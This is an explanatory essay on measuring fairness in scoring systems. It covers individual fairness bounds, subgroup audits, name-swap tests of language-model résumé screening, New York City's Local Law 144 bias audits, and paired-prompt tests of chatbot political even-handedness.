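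The results also depended on how the audit combined the ten comparisons. Taking the median, or an average without the extremes, made the audit more stable than taking the worst comparison. But taking the worst comparison is closest to individual fairness, because a single pair can violate it.

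## How much unfairness a pairwise condition still allows

A firm that has to use a fixed similarity measure can still open a gap between two groups by contracting or folding its scores. But Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness limits this gap. The difference between the groups' average scores can't exceed the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the least average distance needed to turn one group into the other.

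### Matching one group to the other

The earthmover distance between two piles of earth is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. For two groups with the same number of people, it is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by matching each member of one group with a different member of the other.

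The proof takes three steps:

1. Match every member of group a with a member of group b in any way.
2. If the scores are individually fair, the two scores in each match differ by no more than the distance between the two people.
3. The group gap equals the average difference in score across the matches, counting leads as positive and deficits as negative. So it can't exceed the average distance.

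In symbols, for matched people p and q:

group gap ≤ average of |M(p) − M(q)| ≤ average of d(p, q)

This holds for every matching, so the best one gives the tightest limit. Dwork and colleagues mention this argument in a remark, but their main proof uses linear programming, which also shows that the limit can't be tightened without adding another requirement. As long as no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair system produces a gap equal to the earthmover distance.

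### A limit of 0.08

In the two-group example, both groups of job applicants started with an average score of 0.48. Contracting the 0.4–0.5 range opened a gap of 0.02, and folding it opened one of 0.04. If the distance between two applicants is the difference between their original scores, this is one of the best ways to match the groups:

| Share of each group | Group a's scores | Group b's scores | Average distance | Contribution to the total |
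|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.08, so no individually fair score can put the two groups' averages further apart than that.

A wider fold, from 0.35 to 0.5, reaches the limit. Under the original scores, the weakest fifth of group a trail their matches by 0.2, while another 40% of the group lead theirs by 0.1. These differences cancel out, so the groups start with equal averages. The fold moves group a's middle applicants from 0.4–0.5 to 0.3–0.2 but leaves their matches in group b at 0.35, so the 40% who led by 0.1 now trail by 0.1. Group a's average falls to 0.29 and group b's to 0.37.

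A change that preserves everyone's order can erase a lead but can't reverse it. Contracting the same range to 0.35 erases the lead and leaves a gap of 0.04. In general, if two groups start level and distance is the difference in original scores, an order-preserving change can open at most half the gap that individual fairness allows. Räz's suggested rule, that scores should preserve order where it matters, would therefore halve the worst-case gap.

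The wide fold would also hurt the firm. Everyone above the folded range would lose 0.3, so applicants who had scored between 0.6 and 0.65 would rank behind the 60% of group b at 0.35.

A gap of 0.08 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can matter a lot when opportunities are scarce. If the scores are chances of an interview and the average chance is 10%, one group could have a 6% chance and the other 14%. Dwork and colleagues also considered a version of the condition that limits the ratio between two people's chances. Under that version, the chances of two people 0.1 apart can differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. The earthmover limit still applies, but the largest possible gap may be lower, and Dwork and colleagues left its exact value open.

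The limit depends only on the similarity measure and on who is in each group, so a regulator could calculate it before the firm scores anyone. It applies to any two groups, including ones nobody has thought to compare. If every member of one group has a near-twin in the other, the groups' average scores must be almost equal, however the firm sets them.

But the limit is useless under the discrete measure. If every two different people are at distance 1, the earthmover distance between two groups is also 1, and a score from 0 to 1 can't produce a gap larger than 1 anyway.

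### Groups that are far apart

Individual fairness gives little protection to a group that differs a lot from everyone else. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with loan advertisements. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a protected group. A similarity measure based on credit scores divides the population into two clusters. The low-credit cluster contains 90 members of the protected group and 90 other people, and the high-credit cluster contains the remaining 10 members and 810 others. People in the same cluster are nearly identical on the measure, and the clusters are far apart.

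A lender could reasonably show the low-credit cluster a loan with worse terms. But a lender who wanted to get rid of the protected group could show that cluster a hostile message instead. The message would drive away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else. No pair would violate the condition, because everyone in a cluster sees the same message. If the clusters are at distance 1, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.8, since 80% of the protected group would have to move to the other cluster to match everyone else.

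If the lender also had to satisfy parity, and the whole protected group were in the low-credit cluster, the group's members would have to see the better offer as often as everyone else. Their neighbours in the cluster would have to get the same treatment, so the lender would have to treat the two clusters almost identically.

Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the pairwise condition within each group, relaxing it for pairs from different groups, and requiring parity between the groups. Their algorithm matches members of the protected group with people outside it so that the total distance between matches is as small as possible, then gives those members the treatment their matches receive. A firm can't meet this version of parity by choosing the weakest members of the protected group. However, two similar people from different groups are no longer guaranteed similar treatment.

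### The limit in elections

The rule that districts must have equal populations allows much larger distortions. With two parties and equal turnout, a party wins a district with just over half its votes. Suppose a party has a share V of the statewide vote, where V is below one half. A mapmaker who could put voters in any district could give the party just over half the votes in as many districts as possible and none in the others. The party would then win nearly 2V of the seats. For example, a party with 41% of the vote could win eight seats out of ten. A hostile mapmaker could instead spread the party's voters evenly across the districts, and the party would win no seats, like red on the uniform map.

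The earthmover limit shrinks to zero as two groups become more alike, but similarity between parties does not narrow the range of possible election results. A party with 49% of the vote could win almost 98% of the seats or none, even if its voters differed from the other party's only in how they voted.

Geography limits what real mapmakers can do, but that doesn't always help voters. *Locally Fair Partitioning* (2021) uses the term "natural gerrymandering" for cases where no map can represent all groups because of where people live. Massachusetts is an example because its Republicans are spread evenly across the state.

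The distortion is so large because each district has a cut-off at half the vote. A party that goes from 49% to 51% in a district gains the whole seat. A firm that applies a cut-off to its scores creates a similar jump.

### Adding a cut-off

Suppose a firm selects every applicant who scores above 0.5. In each of two groups, 60% of applicants score below that. In group a, the rest score between 0.5 and 0.6, while in group b, most of the rest score much higher. The firm then lowers every score by 0.1.

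| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Original score between 0.5 and 0.6 | 40% | 10% |
| Original score between 0.7 and 0.9 | none | 30% |
| Selected at first | 40% | 40% |
| Selected after all scores fall by 0.1 | 0% | 30% |

The difference between any two applicants' scores stays the same, so every pair that passed before still passes. The difference between the groups' average scores doesn't change either. An auditor who looked only at the scores would find nothing new, but nobody from group a gets the job.

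With a cut-off, the earthmover distance no longer limits the gap in selection rates. If everyone in group a scored 0.499 and everyone in group b scored 0.501, their scores would differ by only 0.002, but a cut-off at 0.5 would select all of group b and none of group a.

As Räz cautioned, a firm that lowered all its scores would probably lower the cut-off too, and a cut-off of 0.4 would select the same people as before. The firm must also care more about excluding group a than about losing a quarter of the people it would have selected from group b.

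For these reasons, a deliberate shift would probably be rare. But a firm gets the same result if it leaves the scores alone and raises the cut-off to 0.6, which it might do just because it has fewer vacancies. Checking the scores for manipulation would not help in that case, so the auditor has to compare selection rates at the cut-off the firm actually uses.

A lottery would restore some of the protection. Suppose the chance of selection rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55. The chance then changes ten times as fast as the score, so the gap in selection rates can be at most ten times the earthmover distance. For the groups at 0.499 and 0.501, the chances would be 49% and 51%. Ben-David and colleagues include such a factor, L, in their version of the condition, which limits the difference between two people's results to L times the distance between them. A steeper lottery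 needs a larger L, and no finite L is enough for a hard cut-off.

### Checking every subgroup

Comparing selection rates for the two groups would expose the effect of the cut-off, but an auditor can miss unfairness to groups that he or she doesn't compare. The example in which Kearns and colleagues imagined a system that accepts only black men and white women passes separate checks on race and sex. To catch such cases, they set a limit γ (gamma) and require this of every subgroup:

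(subgroup's share of the population) × (difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

Men, women, black people and white people each have the same acceptance rate as the population overall, 50%, so the difference for each group is zero. Black women make up a quarter of the population and have an acceptance rate of 0%, so their share of the population multiplied by the difference is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

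The formula includes the subgroup's size because an auditor can't reliably estimate the acceptance rate of a very small subgroup, but including it gives small minorities less protection. If γ is 0.01, a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population can have an acceptance rate 50 percentage points below the overall rate and still pass.

An auditor can't require this of every possible subgroup either, because any system that makes mistakes could be called unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore check only subgroups that a simple rule can define, such as a combination of protected attributes or a weighted sum of them that exceeds a threshold.

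With d binary protected attributes, there are 2^d subgroups, so 18 attributes give 262,144. The amount of data needed to check them grows only in proportion to d, so the main difficulty is finding the unfair subgroup among so many, not collecting enough data.

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfair subgroup is equivalent to a well-known machine learning problem, in this case predicting a system's decisions from protected attributes alone. In their example, an auditor who knows only someone's sex or only their race can predict decisions with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. But predicting that the system will reject black women and accept everyone else gives 75% accuracy. When the overall acceptance rate is one half, an auditor can predict decisions better than chance if and only if an unfair subgroup exists, and any rule that does so identifies such a subgroup.

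Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can quickly find the best such rule for all data, even for simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary machine-learning methods often find good rules anyway, so an auditor can use them to look for unfair subgroups. Finding one proves that the system is unfair, but the system may still be unfair if the auditor finds none.

Kearns and colleagues also built this search into training, as a game between two algorithms:

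1. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of prediction errors and penalties for unfairness.
2. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation and adds a penalty for it.
3. They repeat this many times. The final system chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

A single round could fix the problem for one subgroup by making it worse for another, but the auditor would then penalise that too. One version provably comes close to the most accurate fair system within a reasonable number of rounds, if both algorithms can solve their search problems. A simpler version runs faster but has a weaker guarantee. In a test on a dataset about communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes, it produced roughly equal false positive rates across subgroups while keeping the predictions useful.

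In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested the method more extensively and found large gains in fairness with a mild loss of accuracy. Systems trained to be fair only on single attributes, such as race or sex, remained substantially unfair to subgroups.

Individual fairness has an advantage here because the earthmover limit covers every subgroup without any search. But the limit may be too high to be useful for subgroups far from the rest of the population, and checking their acceptance rates directly will reveal more.

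### Whether group measures are enough

Räz wants to combine individual fairness with a group measure because each can prevent some gerrymandering of the other. Eva thinks group measures are enough on their own. His main objection to the pairwise condition is that there is no principled way to choose the similarity measure. Dwork and colleagues suggested using machine learning to find which traits predict the outcome, and basing the measure on those. But then a second algorithm decides whether the first is fair, and someone has to check the second one too. Using the pairwise condition for that check would require another similarity measure.

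Several models can also predict an outcome equally well while relying on different traits, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Each would produce a different similarity measure. Dwork and colleagues suggested giving people a say in how the system compares them with others. Eva replies that someone with an optimistic view of race relations might choose a measure that can't detect racial bias. By contrast, he sees an obvious measure of similarity for groups, which is how many members of each group have the trait being predicted.

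Eva then goes through six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues wanted their condition to prevent. Four involve treating a group worse, either openly or through a proxy such as where people live. He argues that base rate tracking, which compares the difference between groups' average scores with the difference in how common the trait is in each group, detects these four about as well as the pairwise condition does.

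The other two, the self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism, are harder for Eva. In reverse tokenism, a firm rejects a well-qualified person from outside the protected group so that it can point to this "token rejectee" when members of the protected group complain. Both practices can leave a group's average almost unchanged, so he relies on other group measures, such as error rates, to detect them.

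A group's error rates can reveal systematic mistreatment but not the mistreatment of one person. In a group with 500 qualified members, wrongly rejecting one more of them raises the rate of wrongful rejections by 0.2 percentage points, too small a change to notice. Comparing the rejected person with an equally qualified person who was accepted would expose the problem.

Group measures can also conflict with one another. Eva himself cites a proof that base rate tracking is incompatible with equal false positive and false negative rates except in trivial cases. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* similarly explains that statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration, which requires scores to match how often the outcome occurs, can't all hold if the outcome is more common in one group than in another. An auditor who replaced the pairwise condition with several group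 measures would have to decide which ones could fail and by how much. That choice involves moral judgement, as does choosing a similarity measure.

### Evidence that one person can use

Ben-David and colleagues look at what a person would need in order to prove unfair treatment. A rejected university applicant who later does well elsewhere has shown that the university made a mistake. To show that the rejection was unfair, the applicant needs a comparison, such as a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades.

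A fairness rule has finite evidence if some fixed number of people is always enough to prove a violation. Two are enough for individual fairness, but other rules can require more. Ben-David and colleagues propose a rule under which anyone whose features lie between those of several accepted people must also be accepted. With two features, such as experience and a test score, it takes at most four people to prove a violation: three accepted applicants and a rejected one inside the triangle they form. When there are more than two possible results, their rule requires that a person in between do at least as well as the worst-treated of the others.

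This version would catch some folds that the pairwise condition misses. Suppose the original score depended only on experience and the firm folded the middle of the range. Some applicants with moderate experience would then score lower than both someone with less experience and someone with more. A contraction would still pass, because it keeps applicants in the same order.

The original definition of individual fairness also doesn't identify who was treated unfairly. If Petra scores 0.70 and Quentin 0.55 although they are only 0.1 apart, the definition doesn't show whether her score is too high or his is too low. Ben-David and colleagues think a useful rule should identify the person who was treated worse. They can then compare groups using evidence about individuals, by calculating what share of each group's members could prove mistreatment.

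This would be useful in court, where a plaintiff has to show personal harm, as in *Gill v. Whitford*. But it can't detect a contraction or fold of an individually fair score, because no member of either group would have proof of mistreatment.

Violations can also be easy to remove without helping anyone. Ben-David and colleagues imagine a set of similar people of whom only one gets a favourable decision. In a set of 100, the other 99 can complain. The firm can remove every violation by reversing the one favourable decision, which harms that person and does nothing for the other 99.

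Pairwise and group measures each miss something that the other can catch, so Räz's combination is more convincing than either type alone.

### Testing only some of the pairs

An auditor rarely checks all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 applicants. Random sampling works well if violations are common. If 1% of pairs violate the condition, a random sample of 300 will include at least one violation about 95% of the time.

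Checking a random sample of pairs works badly when the system scores only a few people unfairly. Suppose it gives one applicant an unfairly low score, and 20 other applicants are similar enough for a comparison to reveal this. Only those 20 pairs violate the condition, about 0.004% of all pairs. A random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 4% chance of including one, and the auditor would need to sample about 75,000 pairs for a 95% chance.

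Sampling people instead of pairs takes less work, because 100 people provide 4,950 pairs. Ben-David and colleagues calculate the expected number of violations in such a sample by multiplying the number of pairs by the share that violate the condition, which here gives 4,950 × 0.00004, or about 0.2. But the chance of finding any violation is only about 9%, because the wronged applicant has a 10% chance of being in the sample. When the applicant is included, the sample usually contains several violations.

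An auditor is much more likely to find a violation by testing only similar pairs. If every applicant has 20 close matches, there are 10,000 such pairs, and a random sample of 1,000 has about an 88% chance of including a violation. The auditor needs a similarity measure good enough to find the matches. This test also misses violations between people who are moderately far apart, whose scores may still differ by more than the condition allows.

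Some auditors average the violations over the whole population, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes as more tractable. Averaging is useful for comparing systems, but it hides isolated victims because 20 bad pairs barely change an average over half a million.

No sample of pairs would reveal the contraction in the two-group example, and detecting the gap of 0.02 between the groups' average scores takes a fairly large sample. With 100 applicants drawn at random from each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.023, larger than the gap itself. The gap reaches twice its standard error with about 530 applicants from each group.

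## Résumé screening tested by changing only the name

A matched-résumé test swaps the name on a résumé for one associated with another group and checks whether the result changes. Economists developed the method to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to large U.S. companies found a smaller gap of about two percentage points.

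### Pairs that differ only in name

Let M(x, n) be the score a model gives to résumé x under the name n. The test requires

M(x, n) = M(x, n′) for every résumé x and any two names n and n′.

Changing only the name on a résumé tests individual fairness for people who differ only in name. The test never compares résumés that differ in other ways, so any model that ignores names will pass, even if it scores the rest of the résumé absurdly.

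Suppose a model takes 10 points off for a feature that 60% of group a and 20% of group b have. The deduction doesn't depend on the name, so the model passes every name swap. But group a loses an average of 6 points and group b an average of 2. If the groups would otherwise have had equal averages, group a is now 4 points behind.

Whether this is unfair depends on the job. If the feature is the lack of a driving licence, a firm hiring delivery drivers has a good reason for the deduction, but a firm hiring accountants who never drive doesn't, and its deduction falls mostly on group a. The size of the deduction matters too. If people with the feature do the job slightly worse, so that a deduction of 3 points would be accurate, only 1.2 points of the gap are justified. To find that out, the auditor needs to know how people with and without the feature perform once hired, which swapping names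 doesn't measure.

An unjustified deduction of this kind breaks individual fairness, unlike Räz's contractions and folds. Two accountants who differ only in whether they have a driving licence should be at distance zero, but the model scores them 10 points apart. An auditor could find this by scoring the same résumé with and without the licence, but would first have to suspect that the licence affected the score.

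A model can also fail every name swap and still produce equal averages. If it added 4 points for any name associated with group a, the gap between the groups' averages would disappear, but every résumé would score 4 points higher with a group a name than with a group b name.

### Language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. They created fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and asked each model for a yes-or-no decision on calling each one for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.

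The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, about as much as the human employers did in the larger experiment. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. In a similar test of gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the other 12 models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

These gaps are averages, so failures in opposite directions cancel out, and a study that tests pairs can still report only a group result. The model with the 3.01-point gap, a small version of Meta's Llama, gave different answers for 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The Black name must have done better in about 2,180 of them and the White name in about 1,460. If the 3,643 pairs had split evenly, the gap would have been zero, even though changing the name would still have changed the answer for 15% of pairs. Some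 of those changes may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, but that would not make the applicants any better off.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) investigated whether models that look unbiased on simple prompts remain so in more realistic conditions. They took 111 real IT résumés, varied the names, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts that gave few details about the job, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

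The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page to the prompt. With details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates.

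A model's good result on a simple prompt is weak evidence of how it will behave in a recruiter's software. The model's explanations also may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either one.

Karvonen and Marks also tested for bias that can't be found by changing only the name. They left the names out and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but further evidence suggests that race played a part. Using a separate set of examples, Karvonen and Marks found the pattern of internal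 activity that distinguished Black from White candidates, then set it to a neutral midpoint while the model read each résumé. This greatly reduced the gap between colleges and kept the gaps below 2.5 points in all their tests. The method might not remove a penalty unrelated to how the model represents race, such as a deduction for lacking a driving licence.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, studied pay instead of callbacks. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men.

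The men's and women's versions had the same work history, education and skills, but they differed in wording as well as name. A man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues tested the effects of gender markers and wording separately, using 300 résumés and four of the models. When the wording was the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of eight combinations of model and role. Stereotypically male wording raised it in all eight. The wording therefore works much like the feature in the 10-point example, and a test that changed only the name would miss its effect. Keita and colleagues chose the wording to match stereotypes, so how much this matters in practice depends on how differently men and women describe themselves.

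### Why the studies disagree

The first two studies found that recent models mostly favour women, while the third found higher salary estimates for men, perhaps partly because the questions differed. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for callbacks by 2.12 percentage points, while a DeepSeek model in the salary study gave men higher estimates.

Results on race conflict too. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. An experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs and loans and in medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected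 the results about as much as the names did.

An auditor can therefore get a different result by changing the model, the prompt, the question or the cue. A vendor that wanted its product to pass could test it with a short prompt and sell it with a longer one. The experiments show that this is possible, but not that any vendor has done it.

### New York City's selection-rate ratios

New York City chose a group measure. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

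impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's rate is 0.98 times the men's. The auditor must repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. Checking the combinations would expose a system that accepts only black men and white women, like the one Kearns and colleagues imagined.

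Under the four-fifths rule, U.S. agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the ratios are, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide much of the effect of a high cut-off. In the 10-point example, suppose the groups are the same size and that, before the deduction, scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90 in both groups, both for people with the feature and for people without it. After the deduction, people with the feature score from 40 to 80, and the median for all applicants is 66.

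| | Group a | Group b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 64 | 68 | |
| Share above the median of 66 | 45% | 55% | 0.82 |
| Share above a cut-off of 80 | 10% | 20% | 0.50 |

The published ratio would be 0.82, just above four-fifths. But a firm that interviews only applicants who score above 80 would choose people from group b twice as often. When the city was drafting the rule, the auditing company Holistic AI warned of a related problem in a comment recorded on the city's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The company said the measure "can be fooled by bimodal distributions", in which scores form two clusters.

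### What employers can decide

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers can therefore avoid being covered by having human managers play the main part in decisions, according to *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips. State lawmakers have proposed bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue.

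Employers also have a lot of choice over which data the audit uses. They can pool their records with those of other firms that use the same tool, even if those firms hire for different jobs. They can limit the records to one period or region, though the summary should explain why. An auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data. The city has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data.

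The choice of test data could turn the group measure back into a name-swap test. If the test data consisted of the same résumés under different names, every group would have the same qualifications and the same share of people with any given feature. A model that ignored names would then get a ratio of exactly 1 for every group, even if it took 10 points off for a feature that is much more common among real applicants from one group.

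Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, reviewed all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Most used historical records, but some of the test data had little value. One audit used a random-number generator to make up applicants' scores, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law excludes those people from the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the excluded applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them all. This is an extreme case, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the excluded applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

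### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers publish audits. Researchers checked 267 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers have so much say in whether the law covers their tools.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The state's auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the right department. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's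 summary of these findings, adds that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Penalties under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The law was apparently still in force in late 2026. The city's record lists the 2023 rule as adopted, with no later amendment. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated hiring tools because the department now had more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner.

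### Evidence of deliberate gaming

None of these studies or reviews documents an employer or vendor deliberately altering a tool to pass a test. Gerchick and colleagues describe the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the best-looking results, but they don't report any cases of it.

The closest thing to evidence is about which audits employers publish. The researchers who checked the 267 employers noticed that most published audits met the four-fifths rule, although other research suggested that many tools do not. They inferred that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding bad ones. A company's lawyers might well decide that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit.

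In the later review, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish unfavourable numbers. This is weak evidence against selective publication, because an audit can easily contain 20 ratios and so has many chances to include a low one. In the earlier study, 4% of the ratios were below 0.8. If each of 20 ratios independently had a 4% chance of being that low, 56% of audits would include at least one. Withholding an audit differs from fairness gerrymandering because it changes only what the public can see, not the scores.

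## Chatbots tested with mirrored political requests

A mirrored pair is two requests that are alike except that they come from opposite political sides. AI developers use such pairs to test their models for political bias. The responses are harder to compare than scores for two résumés that differ only in the name, where an auditor can expect the same score for both. A chatbot asked to argue for gun control and then against it must write two different essays, and someone has to judge whether it served both users equally well.

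Many people now discuss politics with chatbots. About 10% of U.S. conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on the day of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an automated test called Paired Prompts in November 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration was then stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's own explanation, in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), is that a model fails to help people form their own judgements if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments.

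Anthropic also acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition. Paired requests avoid part of this problem because an auditor only has to judge whether two opposing essays on abortion are about equally good, not what a perfectly neutral one would look like. OpenAI instead scores answers one at a time, which requires a standard for what a fair answer contains. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists five kinds of bias, including language that dismisses the user's viewpoint and coverage that favours one perspective when the user hasn't asked for that.

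Anthropic's test covers 150 topics in U.S. politics, each with two opposing positions. It puts both positions through nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story or evaluating the evidence, which makes 1,350 pairs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then grades the answers. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* sets out its three measures:

- **Even-handedness.** The grader reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of more than one half. For arguments, it considers evidence and persuasiveness, and for stories, creativity and execution.
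- **Opposing perspectives.** The grader rates each answer separately from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, so much hedging that the position is hard to make out. Ratings of 4 and 5 count towards the score.
- **Refusals.** The grader rates how far each answer does what the user asked. Caveats and warnings don't count as refusing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 97% of the pairs for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation), but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

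The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favours. Llama 4 failed 34% of the pairs, and those failures could all have favoured one party or split evenly. The average gap in the résumé study by Gao and colleagues did show a direction, but it hid the failures that cancelled out.

Newer Claude models score higher. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 passed 98.3% of the pairs without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The number of failed pairs fell from about 69 to 23. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated the same month, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

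The October figures are harder to assess. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, says Anthropic reported a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The site says it found no pair count or grader for that run. In the site's own test, a judge from another developer passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That sample is too small to confirm 99%, since a model that fails one pair in 12 would still pass all 36 about 4% of the time.

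### Balance by uniform caution

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, looked for subtler differences. In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to attack Christianity and gave a long list of harms that it blamed on the religion and its institutions. When asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack, criticised particular laws and movements, and stressed how varied Muslims are. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, so a user who sees only one is unlikely to notice any bias.

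Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on the left and the right, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The prompts ask for both a positive and a negative case about each subject. Two measures follow:

- **Sentiment consistency.** A judge model reads the two answers together and looks for 38 techniques, such as cherry-picking facts or highlighting one side's most embarrassing supporters. It grades the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
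- **Helpfulness consistency.** A judge grades each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the score is the average. Despite its name, this measure doesn't compare the two answers.

The table shows scores for Qwen3-14B, a small open model, before and after the training Phan and colleagues designed, and for six leading models. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
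|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

Some of these models do far better on Anthropic's Paired Prompts test. When Phan and colleagues also ran that test, GPT-5.5 passed 90% of the pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 91%. The two tests use different requests and check for different faults, so a 98% score on Paired Prompts does not mean that a model is biased only 2% of the time.

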